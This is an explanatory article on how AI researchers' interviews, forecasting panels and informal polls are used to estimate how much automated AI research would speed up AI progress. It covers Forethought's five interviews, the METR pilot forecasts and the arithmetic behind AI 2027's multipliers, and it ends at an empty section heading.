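# Asking AI researchers how much automated colleagues would speed up their work

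## What researchers are asked and what a progress multiplier measures

AI companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, and forecasters want to know how much faster AI would improve if it did all of that research. No company has reached that point, so forecasters have asked AI researchers to imagine it and estimate the speedup. In March 2024, interviewers described roughly the following scenario to five current and former employees of leading AI companies. Computing power keeps growing as it has in recent years, but from today their company has 30 AI copies of every employee, each as able as the original and 30 times as fast. The interviewers asked how long a past project that had taken at least a month would take in this scenario, and what would keep it from going faster. They also asked how long the leading companies would need for the progress they would otherwise make in the next three,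 ten or thirty years. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, includes the full script.

Forecasters need the answer because it sets the starting speed in models of AI that improves AI. Such a model may begin with an estimate of how long human researchers alone would take to get from one level of AI ability to the next. The modeller divides that time by the speedup from AI help, and the better AI that results gives a larger speedup for the next step. An error in the first speedup therefore carries into every later step. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, noted that in some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate happen within months.

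Current measurements cover much less automation than the interview scenario describes. For the newest, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team examined Anthropic's internal data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its Claude models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic had automated only part of its research at the time, whereas the interview scenario gives a company 900 times as much research labour. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also points out that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and reveal little about how well AI can come up with research ideas and rank them.

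### The progress multiplier

The number forecasters want is usually called the progress multiplier. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, defines it as how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. "Software" here means the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI, so the definition excludes gains from buying more chips.

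The test compares two versions of the leading AI company. Staff at the first use AI in their research as they normally would, while staff at the second may not use any AI from after 2024 to speed up their work. Neither company may add much computing power. A multiplier of 5 means the second company would need five weeks to make as much progress as the first makes in one.

Kokotajlo and Lifland settle several awkward cases in an appendix, using rules they admit are inelegant. The company without AI help may still run experiments on AI models, since otherwise it would have nothing to study, and it may use models to generate training data. It may not use models to choose experiments or write the code. It has the staff that the leading company would have had if past hiring trends had continued. Otherwise, a company could raise its multiplier just by dismissing the people whose work AI had taken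 over, because the comparison company would shrink while the AI stayed the same.

The multiplier accounts for bottlenecks in computing power, but not for discoveries getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones. A multiplier of 5 means that one year with AI brings the progress that five years without it would have brought. With a fixed staff and fixed computing power, the fifth of those years would probably have yielded less than the first, so the growth rate of software efficiency rises by less than a factor of five. The forecasters behind AI 2027 overlooked this difference. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which renames the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift", reports that their earlier model of the years before full coding automation implicitly let a permanent uplift of 2 permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency.

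The comparison would also stop making sense if AI made discoveries that people would never have made, because no number of weeks without AI would match one week with it. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge this problem and say they are unsure how to handle it. It matters little for multipliers of 5 or 10, but more for the values in the thousands that their scenario eventually reaches.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

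Two researchers who agree on everything AI would do in their laboratory can still give different estimates of the speedup, because one is thinking of individual tasks and the other of the whole field. For example, suppose a team at an AI company spends ten weeks on a method for training models with less computing power. The team spends four weeks writing and fixing code, three choosing experiments and interpreting the results, and three waiting for experiments to finish. Then it gets an AI tool that makes coding four times as fast and changes nothing else.

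| Quantity | Effect on the project | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Task speed | Coding falls from 4 weeks to 1 | 4 |
| Research labour | The team's own work falls from 7 weeks to 4 | 1.75 |
| Software progress (the progress multiplier) | The whole project falls from 10 weeks to 7 | 1.43 |
| Overall AI progress | Half of progress runs at 1.43, half at the old pace | 1.21 |

A researcher who says "AI makes me four times faster" may mean only the first row. According to Forethought's list of the interviewees' estimates, an interviewee who said that bug-free experiments would bring a twofold speedup normally meant that the experimental part of a project would take half as long, and the project as a whole might speed up much less.

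Research labour is hard to express as one number because a company can have faster workers or more of them. Forethought multiplies 30 copies by 30 times the speed to get 900 times the labour. That is correct as a count of working hours, but extra copies have to divide the work and coordinate, and some steps cannot start before others end. In the AI Futures Project's model, multiplying the number of coders by some factor helps roughly as much as multiplying their speed by the square root of that factor, so 30 times as many coders are worth about as much as the original coders working 5.5 times as fast.

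Software progress depends on waiting for experiments as well as on labour, and the tool does not shorten the wait. Even the figure of 1.43 assumes that only one team has the tool. If every team in the company coded faster, they would all send experiments to the same chips sooner, and the longer queue would push the company's multiplier below 1.43. Better experiments could push it above. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), which draws on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers about their work, leaves it unclear how automating tasks would speed up projects, since the result depends on computing power and on how quickly the value of extra output falls.

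The last row rests on an estimate by Kokotajlo and Lifland that about half of current AI progress comes from using more computing power for training. If software improves *m* times as fast and computing power grows as before, overall progress runs (1 + *m*)/2 times as fast. For a large *m* this is close to half of *m*, so they double an estimate of the overall speedup to get the progress multiplier. Doubling overshoots at low values. For example, an overall speedup of 1.5 corresponds to a multiplier of 2, but doubling gives 3. The difference between overall speedup and progress multiplier affects how to read the interviews, because computing power keeps growing in the scenario and the interviewers asked about the pace of AI capabilities as a whole.

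### The research loop and Amdahl's law

Researchers work in a loop, although the imaginary project represents their work as a block of weeks. They choose an experiment, code it, run it, analyse the result and then choose the next one. Owen's interviewees described their work in much the same way. They spend relatively little time setting the research direction, though a project depends on it, and a lot of time coding and debugging. They also thought coding and debugging would be easier to automate than forming hypotheses or interpreting results.

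In practice, the research loop contains smaller loops. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe teams that first test an idea in tiny runs to find the bugs, then in a small training run, and scale up only the ideas that pass these tests. While one team writes code, the company's chips run another team's experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland sort the activities into two groups, selecting experiments (which includes interpreting them) and implementing them. They expect AI to master implementation first, because there is plenty of code to train on and code is easier to check than a judgment about which experiment to run.

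If AI speeds up only part of the loop, the rest limits the gain. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, states the limit exactly. When a part that takes a share *p* of the time becomes *s* times as fast, the whole runs

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Coding takes 40% of the imaginary project. Making it four times as fast gives the 1.43 in the table, and making it 30 times as fast gives 1.63. If coding became instant, the loop would run 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as fast, and no further improvement in coding speed could add anything. For instant coding to make the loop five times as fast, coding would have to take up 80% of the time to begin with.

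Sceptics of large multipliers extend this argument to the automation of research in general. They argue that if some task, such as gathering data from people, takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, AI research can never go more than ten times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that the speed of today's tasks does not limit the speed of progress. They imagine an AI that is worse than people at implementing experiments but far better at selecting them. Implementation takes half of the researchers' time and gets no faster, so Amdahl's law would allow at most a doubling. But if the AI picks experiments that teach the researchers several times as much, progress can more than double. In the ten-week project, AI might leave every task as slow as before but choose experiments so well that the team achieves as much as three ordinary projects would have, making the multiplier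 3.

The reply is logically correct, because Amdahl's law gives the number of turns of the loop in a given time, and a progress multiplier also depends on how much each turn achieves. But it doesn't establish how much better the choice of experiments could get, and Forethought's interviewees disagreed about that. One thought that near-perfect experimental design would add little to what competent researchers already do. Another suspected that a small share of experiments is worth far more than the rest, in which case an automated company might run many more of the valuable ones.

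The reply also fits an AI with excellent judgment much better than one that is only a superb coder. For the coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland need a less direct argument. They argue that when coding takes almost no effort, teams can catch bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early and use smaller experiments, so the same chips produce more results. That shortens the waiting and lets a fast coder beat the limit of 1.67, but the time saved has to be estimated separately because it can't be derived from the law.

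### The superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher

AI 2027 attaches its multipliers to two milestones that correspond to the two groups of activities. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder as an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder and finishes such tasks in a thirtieth of the time, not counting the time that experiments take to run. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. People still decide what to try. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard of speed and numbers for all research work, including the choice of experiments, and matches the company's best researcher. Matching the best is a higher bar than in the interviews, where each copy was only as good as the employee it replaced.

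Kokotajlo and Lifland put the multiplier at 5 for the superhuman coder and 25 for the superhuman AI researcher. They think human researchers alone would need about four years to get from the first to the second, unless the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. A constant multiplier of 5 would shorten those four years to just under ten months, and a constant 25 would shorten them to about two months. In their simulation, the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 along the way, and the median time is 0.3 years.

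In December 2025 the AI Futures Project redefined "superhuman AI researcher", dropping the requirements of 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. The AI now has to match the research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) of a human research staff whose members are all as good as the company's best. It must also be able to replace the company's whole coding staff, a milestone the group calls the Automated Coder. An AI could meet the new definition while adding much less labour than one that met the April definition, so the estimate of 25 does not apply to the new definition.

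Some of the evidence on the size of the multiplier comes from researchers' judgments, which forecasters have gathered in interviews, panels and short polls and used to fit models. Controlled trials of AI tools show how well people judge such speedups by comparing their estimates with measured results. Measurements inside AI companies come closest to measuring the multiplier itself, but like the trials, they cover only partial automation.

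## Interviews and forecasting panels on fully automated AI research

Forethought's interviews come closest to asking researchers directly for the number that forecasters need. Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five researchers from their professional networks in March 2024 and published the study in March 2025. At the time of the interviews, AI help with research mostly meant tools that wrote short pieces of code, so none of the five had worked with anything like 30 fast copies of every colleague.

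### The order of the questions

Each interview began with the past project, which the researcher knew well. The interviewer went through the bottlenecks the researcher had named and asked whether abundant AI labour could get round each one. The interviewer then asked about quality, specifically whether a large number of automated researchers could have added a lot of value to the project other than by finishing it sooner. Questions about the pace of the whole field came after these.

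The interviewer also had a list of possible ways to work around a shortage of computing power: bug-free experiments, better experimental design, smaller experiments, and a better division of chips and staff between teams. The interviewer normally went through this list after asking about overall pace, but was supposed to do so straight away if the interviewee brought up computing power while answering that question. Most interviewees saw computing power as the main constraint, so some may have settled on an overall figure after thinking about workarounds and others before.

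The interviewers were prepared to clarify, if asked, that the company could move copies between jobs and that the copies had their own computing power, so running them took no chips away from experiments.

### What the five researchers answered

Forethought lists most of the answers as lengths of time. Dividing the normal time by the time in the scenario turns them into speedups.

| Researcher | Past project | 3 years of progress | 10 years of progress | 30 years of progress | Other period |
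|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 (takes 2 years) | 2 to 2.5 (takes 4 or 5 years) | 3 (takes 10 years) | |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | | | | 3.3 (5 years' progress takes 18 months) |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps far more | | | | 20 (60 years' progress takes 3 years) |
| 4 | 10 | 10 (takes 0.3 years) | 2.5 to 3.3 (takes 3 or 4 years) | | |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 (takes 1 year) | 5 to 10 (takes 1 or 2 years) | | |

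Researcher 1 said that the project would go "50% faster", which the table lists as 1.5 times the speed. If the researcher meant that it would take half the time, the figure would be 2. Researcher 3 thought an eight-month project would have taken three or four weeks, and called this estimate conservative. They saw some chance of finishing in two to seven days, which would be roughly 35 to 120 times faster.

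Forethought summarises the answers about overall pace as a range from 2 to 20, although the lowest figure on its list is 1.5. The five interviewees heard the same scenario, but the highest figure is more than ten times the lowest. The median is 3.3 whether it is calculated from each person's answer for the period closest to three years or the period closest to ten. In both cases the median is Researcher 2's answer, so replacing one interviewee could easily have changed it.

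These are speedups of overall AI progress, so an answer of 3.3 corresponds to a progress multiplier of about 5.7 if computing power accounts for half of progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the interviews as one source for the multipliers in AI 2027. Forethought's later *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses an initial speedup of software progress between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, and researcher surveys are one of its several inputs.

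### Why the speedup changes with the period

Three researchers answered for more than one period, and they disagreed about whether the speedup grows or shrinks over longer periods. Researcher 1's estimate rises from 1.5 over three years' worth of progress to 3 over thirty years' worth. Researcher 5's rises from 3 to between 5 and 10, while Researcher 4's falls from 10 to about 3.

The fall is steeper than those averages suggest. In Researcher 4's answer, the company makes the first three years' worth of progress in under four months, then takes another 2.7 to 3.7 years to make the next seven years' worth. Progress after the initial burst is therefore only about 2 to 2.6 times as fast as normal. Researcher 1's answer implies that progress instead speeds up over time, with the last twenty years' worth made at 3.3 to 4 times the normal speed. Researcher 5's figures are too coarse for this calculation,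 since three years' progress would take one year and ten years' progress might also take one.

Forethought reports a possible reason for each direction, without saying which researcher gave it. One interviewee expected the company to use up the readily available advances first, after which further improvements to algorithms would bring less and less unless computing power grew to match. Another expected a new paradigm within three to ten years, comparable to the discovery of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory research leading to it.

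The scenario itself gives another reason to expect a fall. Ten years of AI progress normally comes with ten years of growth in computing power. A company that makes the same progress in three years gets only three years of that growth, so it has to make the later discoveries with far fewer chips than researchers would normally have at that stage. The shortfall grows as the faster research continues.

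The interviewers specified how able the copies were at the start but not whether the company could later replace them with better ones. An interviewee who imagined the copies improving would have reason to give a higher speedup for a longer period. A company would also need time to reorganise around its new workforce, and that delay would take up a larger share of a short period than of a long one.

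The speedup at the start matters most for a model of self-improving AI, and it is also what the researchers disagree about most. Researchers 1 and 4 differ by a factor of almost seven on the first three years' worth of progress, but they nearly agree on ten years' worth, estimating speedups of 2 to 2.5 and 2.5 to 3.3.

### What would hold an automated company back

Most interviewees thought the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One pointed out that jobs were already waiting for computing power, so more labour would not bring an enormous speedup. Another could name many things worth improving, including network architecture, data selection and the numerical precision used in training, but said that testing each change would still take computing power.

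Small experiments might help get around a shortage of chips. They use few chips and most of the work is coding, so fast AI coders could run many more of them. The value of the extra experiments would depend on whether their results carry over to large models. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a company that tested it only on the smallest models could have discarded one of the field's most useful methods. The interviewee thought that finding the smallest experiment that still gives most of the information would solve part of the problem.

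According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the limited data suggest that software alone could not drive a runaway acceleration if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is still unclear whether they have to.

The interviewees also differed on how much an automated company could gain from better organisation. One saw little room for improvement because companies already plan their chip use carefully, especially for large runs. Another thought human companies waste a lot of effort, since some teams do work of doubtful value and executives can absorb only so much information. AI workers all running on the same model might coordinate better, but this interviewee suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments, which companies manage to run despite the waste. One interviewee imagined that a larger workforce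 of AI copies could create more work for itself because the copies would have to review each other's code, as happens in large human teams.

Some kinds of work need few experiments. One interviewee mentioned prompts and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Another example was fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning uses a fairly small share of computing power, and the interviewee thought a lack of skilled people limits it more than a lack of chips.

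The most ambitious suggestion was to have most of the copies write training data. The company would organise them into a bureaucracy whose joint work is better than any single copy's, train the next model to imitate that work, and then repeat this with the new model. If this worked, the company could use the copies' labour to improve its AI with much less experimentation. Nobody gave a figure for how much this could improve the models.

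One interviewee named a bottleneck in robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors, which need data from the physical world that arrives slowly compared with how fast the copies think. This person would have used the copies' labour to design laboratories that return results faster. The bottleneck matters less for progress in language models and coding than for claims about AI in general.

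### How far the five interviews can be trusted

Forethought's authors think their interviewees best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress over the next decade. All five came from the authors' networks, and they were probably not entirely independent of each other. One said they were glad to hear that other people expected a compute bottleneck, so the interviewer must have told at least one interviewee what others had said. The remark may have come after that person had given all their estimates, in which case it did not affect the estimates.

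The scenario is also unlikely to match what a company would experience. One interviewee thought AI was highly unlikely to match humans in every skill and differ only in speed, and expected it to be much better at some things and worse at others. People might still do some work, such as maintaining data centres and meeting business partners. One interviewee expected a company with so much labour to hire some of it out and spend the earnings on chips, which would break the assumption that computing power grows at its usual rate.

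These differences push the estimate in different directions. Buying extra chips with the copies' earnings would make progress faster than in the scenario the interviewees were given. But a real company would have to run the copies on chips that could otherwise run experiments, which would slow progress. The answers are best read as judgments about the effect of a very large increase in human-level research labour alone, not as forecasts of what will happen at an AI company.

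### Owen's interviews about partial automation

Owen's eight interviews, also from 2024, covered the next five years of the researchers' own work, so they show what these researchers thought about AI that does only part of the job. Four of the eight had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in major open-source projects. The others included graduate students and researchers working on training methods and the inner workings of models.

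Two participants expected that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from a researcher's plain-language description. Judging by how they said they spent their time, this could automate half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants that would fully automate few tasks. The remaining two expected only a modest effect on AI research. One participant thought an assistant working alongside a researcher could add at most 20 to 50% to productivity, and called even that optimistic.

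Owen then described two test tasks and asked what would follow if AI could do them on its own. The first was to replace a component of a language model with a more efficient version, retrain the model and report its performance. The second was to find a difficult bug in GPU code. Six of the eight said that AI with these skills would automate a substantial part of their work. One put the time saved by the first skill at 60%, while another thought it would save hours or days in a months-long project.

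Even if the high estimate is right and researchers no longer have to do 60% of their work, Amdahl's law implies that they can go at most 2.5 times as fast, provided the other 40% takes as long as before. The median answer in the Forethought interviews was higher, but there the copies also took over the remaining 40%.

The two participants who expected little automation also thought that passing the tests would change little. So they doubted the value of automated coding as well as whether AI would learn to do it. One argued that for truly new work, writing the code oneself is part of the research, because a researcher has to know every decision in it to understand what goes wrong later. Forethought's scenario avoids this objection by automating the researcher as well as the coding. In a shorter account of his interviews, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen writes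 that essentially all participants expected automated engineering to speed up AI research substantially once it reached some level of ability. They disagreed about how high that level was.

Three participants worried that the AI agents themselves might need so much computing power that companies would prefer to use their spare chips for experiments and larger models. This is different from the bottleneck in Forethought's study, where the interviewers had ruled out this concern by giving the copies their own computing power.

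So far, the two most optimistic participants look the most accurate. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), published two years after Owen's report, describes a system built by the AI engineer Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent repeatedly changes code, trains a model and decides whether to keep the change. This system weakens the pessimists' forecast more than their argument, which was about how much such an agent would add to serious research.

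### Twenty-five researchers on self-improving AI

Field conducted a larger set of interviews in August and September 2025, reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed to take part, and the interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven participants worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and four had previously worked at such a company. Nine were at universities, and the rest worked for other companies or nonprofits.

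The interviewer asked how AI would change the rate of AI progress, and whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last. The interviewer didn't ask for a multiplier, but a few participants mentioned figures. One company researcher, for example, expected tools that would make their coding five times as fast. That figure is for a single task, so it isn't comparable to the overall figures in Forethought's table.

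Interviewees raised computing power as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews, and data in five. The conversations were open-ended, so the other 14 interviewees may well have agreed that computing power matters without mentioning it. Those who did mention it disagreed about how serious it was. Some considered it an engineering challenge that companies could meet by continuing to scale up, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive growth. One company researcher instead called human time a very important constraint on current progress, and expected it to disappear once models could reliably judge their own answers. If that is right, removing the need for human labour should bring a large speedup. The Forethought interviewee with the backlog of jobs would expect a much smaller one.

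Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two of them said that AI can already produce plenty of ideas, and that the difficulty is picking out the good ones. A doctoral student said this might be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their training data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ideas in advance. Forethought's interviewees did not have to consider any of this, because they were told to assume copies with the same judgment as the people they replaced.

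Participants in 16 interviews expressed some scepticism about explosive growth, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Field later described the interviewees as accepting that AI can improve AI development but disagreeing over whether the improvements would compound. A researcher can expect a large initial speedup and still doubt that it would lead to explosive growth. Of the 21 who gave a clear view, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers.

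Views also differed by workplace. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth. Participants offered several explanations. Company staff see new models early and have watched earlier objections fail, which is a reason to give their estimates more weight. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies want to impress investors. All five of Forethought's interviewees came from the company side, so a sample with more academics would probably have produced lower speedup estimates.

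The counts are somewhat rough. Field alone developed the categories for sorting the answers, and no second person checked them. The team used Anthropic's model Claude to classify participants' positions when comparing groups. The team also chose participants for their range of views, so the proportions do not estimate how common each view is among AI researchers.

### The probability of a threefold acceleration

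In August 2025, METR published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels and studies their accuracy. They asked two groups for probabilities. The first was eight "experts" with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI. Five of them had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning, so the group differed from Forethought's company staff. The second was ten superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of forecasting world events.

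The forecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, some two-year period would bring at least as much AI progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Progress means growth in effective compute, which is how many times more computing power an older model's developers would have needed to match a newer model using the algorithms of their own time. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

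No benchmark covers the full range of these models, from weakest to strongest, so the question relies on a hypothetical expert panel to judge when two models have the same economic value. METR still found signs that some forecasters had understood the terms differently.

Effective compute counts both chips and algorithms, so a threefold acceleration means that overall progress speeds up, as in Forethought's interviews. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, this corresponds to an algorithmic progress multiplier of about 5, which is also AI 2027's figure for the superhuman coder. The forecasters were therefore estimating the chance of a speedup close to the one AI 2027 expects from that milestone, sustained for two years. Both groups thought physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate markedly. They thought the part of AI development most likely to speed up sharply was post-training,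 the work done on a model after its main training run.

The study then asked how the probability would change if AI reached certain levels of research ability.

| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at day-long tasks | little change | little change |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
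| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | more likely than not | some much more sceptical than the experts |

The day-long tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that METR uses to compare AI with human experts. AI beating people on them changed the forecasts little because many forecasters already expected this by 2027. One forecaster also doubted that the benchmark captured the novelty and open-ended planning that speed up research, and cited Owen's interviews as evidence.

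Month-long projects come closer to real research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses the pilot as an example of disagreement about acceleration, points out that benchmark results leave out some real obstacles. Researchers have to handle ambiguous goals, and it can take a long time to find out whether a change to an algorithm helped.

When both groups assumed that AI would succeed at the month-long projects, the gap between their median forecasts of acceleration shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised theirs. They seem to have doubted that AI would become that capable in time. Someone who gave acceleration an 8% chance overall, and an 18% chance if AI succeeded at the projects, could give AI at most a 44% chance of succeeding, since 18% of 44% is about 8%. Any chance of acceleration without that success would lower the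 maximum. The 44% is only an illustration, because group medians need not combine the way one person's probabilities do.

The experts' answers hardly changed. Perhaps most of them already expected AI to pass, or they thought that passing would be weak evidence of acceleration. Their much higher answer for the last condition makes the second explanation more plausible, because it suggests they saw a large gap between completing a month-long project and replacing a researcher.

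Some superforecasters remained sceptical even if AI could replace researchers. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), while the superforecasters were split. The experts' median estimate of the chance of each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling within a year, was above 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when the forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such events.

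### What a probability adds

A point estimate leaves out how sure the person is. A researcher whose best guess is a speedup of 2 may be almost certain that the true figure lies between 1.5 and 2.5, or may see a one-in-five chance that it exceeds 3. Forethought's table mostly lacks this information, which anyone preparing for rapid change needs. Researcher 4 said only that the estimates had "very wide bars". The pilot's answers give the chance of passing one particular threshold but not how far past it the speedup might go, so a forecaster who expects a speedup of 3.1 and one who expects 30 could both answer 90%.

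The probabilities also include doubts about timing, because the last two-year period that could count covers 2027 and 2028. Someone who was certain that full automation would make progress ten times as fast, but expected it in 2032, should have answered close to zero. The experts' 20% therefore does not conflict with Forethought's interviews, in which all five researchers took full automation as given and estimated a speedup of at least 3 for at least one period. When the experts in the pilot assumed something similar, that AI could replace human researchers, they also thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not.

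With only eight experts, one person changing their answer can shift the median, which lies halfway between the fourth and fifth answers. METR reports that participants disagreed by orders of magnitude on several questions, and it treats the results as suggestive.

The unconditional figures may also have been too low. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a different and larger panel answered questions about AI research in November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute published the results. In an earlier study, the institute had found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

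Forecasters who expect AI to gain an ability later than it does will also underestimate the chance of acceleration by a fixed date. That mistake need not affect their estimates of what would happen once AI had the ability, so these conditional probabilities may be more accurate.

Newer forecasts are higher, but they concern different events. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the pilot's range of 8 to 20% as evidence for acceleration, alongside a May 2026 forecast by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Such a system would satisfy much of Forethought's scenario. Whether it would also triple the pace of progress depends on the bottlenecks the interviewees disagreed about, above all the supply of computing power for experiments.

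## Short polls and the arithmetic behind the AI 2027 multipliers

Forethought's interviews gave Kokotajlo and Lifland a few answers about an automated company as a whole. To set the multipliers in AI 2027, they also needed to know how much research speed depends on computing power and on the skill of the researchers, so they used polls of one or two questions each. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland describes combining survey answers with rough calculations to set the multipliers.

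### Ten times more computing power, or ten times less

In two informal polls, researchers estimated how a change in computing power would affect their progress. A Twitter poll covered only a tenfold increase. A Slack poll of AI safety researchers also covered a cut to a tenth.

| Poll | Change in computing power | Research speed compared with now | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 185 answers | 10 times as much | under 1.2: 25.6%; 1.2 to 2: 37.5%; over 2: 36.8% | between 1.2 and 2, towards the high end |
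| Slack, 6 answers | 10 times as much | 1.01 to 1.1; 1.02 to 1.1; 1.1; 1.25; 1.3; over 1.5 | 1.18 |
| Slack, 6 answers | a tenth as much | 0.2; a little under 0.5; 0.5; 0.5 to 0.9; 0.75 to 0.9; 1 | 0.6 |

The six answers about a cut come from five people. One respondent thought a cut would halve the speed of empirical research and leave theory at full speed, and Kokotajlo and Lifland counted this as two answers. If they had counted only the answer about empirical research, which is closer to what AI companies do, the median would have been 0.5.

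The two Slack questions are about opposite changes in computing power, a tenfold cut and a tenfold increase, so the answers should be consistent. In the simplest model, a power law, research speed is proportional to computing power raised to a fixed exponent, so a tenfold increase multiplies speed by the same factor that a tenfold cut divides it by. If a cut leaves researchers at 0.6 of their speed, an increase should make them 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as fast, but the Slack median was only 1.18. If an increase makes them 1.18 times as fast, a cut should leave them at 0.85 of their speed. The answers about a cut imply an exponent of 0.22, and the answers about an increase imply 0.07.

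The Twitter median fits the power law better. It lies about two thirds of the way through the range from 1.2 to 2, at roughly 1.7. But the match with the Slack group's 0.6 may be a coincidence, because the Twitter respondents were different people and Kokotajlo and Lifland thought those respondents' work used more computing power.

A real bottleneck could explain why the Slack respondents expected to lose so much from a cut in computing power and gain so little from an increase. Suppose waiting for experiments takes up 17% of a project, and the researchers' own work takes up the rest. With ten times the computing power, the wait almost disappears and the project goes 1.18 times as fast, which is the Slack median. With a tenth of the computing power, the wait alone takes 1.7 times as long as the whole original project, and research slows to 0.4 of its old speed. This is Amdahl's law again,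 and it produces a bigger asymmetry than the poll did. The 0.4 assumes that researchers don't change how they work. The polled 0.6 falls between that and the power law's 0.85, roughly as one would expect if researchers who lost most of their chips adapted by running smaller experiments or doing more theory.

The mismatch could also come from how people answer. A researcher asked about a cut can see which of their current experiments they would have to give up. When asked about an increase, they have to think of projects they have never planned, and they may count only the time saved on existing ones, in which case 1.18 is too low. Some may also have imagined keeping their present plans after a cut, which would make 0.6 too low as well. With so few answers, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

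They have different consequences for larger changes in computing power. If there is a real bottleneck, each further cut slows progress more than the last, and a power law fitted to one tenfold cut will underestimate the slowdown from a thirtyfold one. *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong that uses the AI Futures Project's later model, also assumes a constant exponent over a tenfold range, though a reply below the post acknowledges that this may not hold today. The exponent again came from polling AI researchers. The post estimates that losing 90% of its computing power would slow a company's progress through an intelligence explosion about sixfold. That is a much bigger effect than the Slack respondents expected, partly because the company also loses chips for training its models and running its AI researchers.

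### If everyone were as good as the best researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland ran the poll about skill themselves between November 2024 and March 2025, asking friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person than if everyone were as good as its median person. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a factor of 4 before seeing the answers. The median of the eight answers was 6.25, or 3.25 for differences in research taste alone.

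An actual company has a mixture of people, so its research already goes faster than it would with an all-median staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that its research speed is halfway between those of the two imaginary companies on a logarithmic scale. Under that assumption, replacing its staff with people as good as the best would make research √6.25, or 2.5, times as fast. They give a 90% range of 1.25 to 5.

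The poll did not ask about the halfway assumption, and the true factor depends on who chooses the company's experiments. It is closer to 1 if the best researchers already decide which experiments everyone else runs, because the company is then already getting much of the benefit of their taste, and closer to 6.25 if most people pursue their own ideas. The best researchers may also get more chips and more promising projects than their colleagues, in which case respondents who judged skill by results would have overestimated the gap in skill.

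Eight friends are a small sample, but Lifland says the forecasters also ran a larger, unpublished survey of researchers at leading AI companies, which gave similar results. He mentions it in a comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the scenario on LessWrong. He adds that they did this survey more quickly, so respondents may have been more confused about the definitions.

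### The multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder

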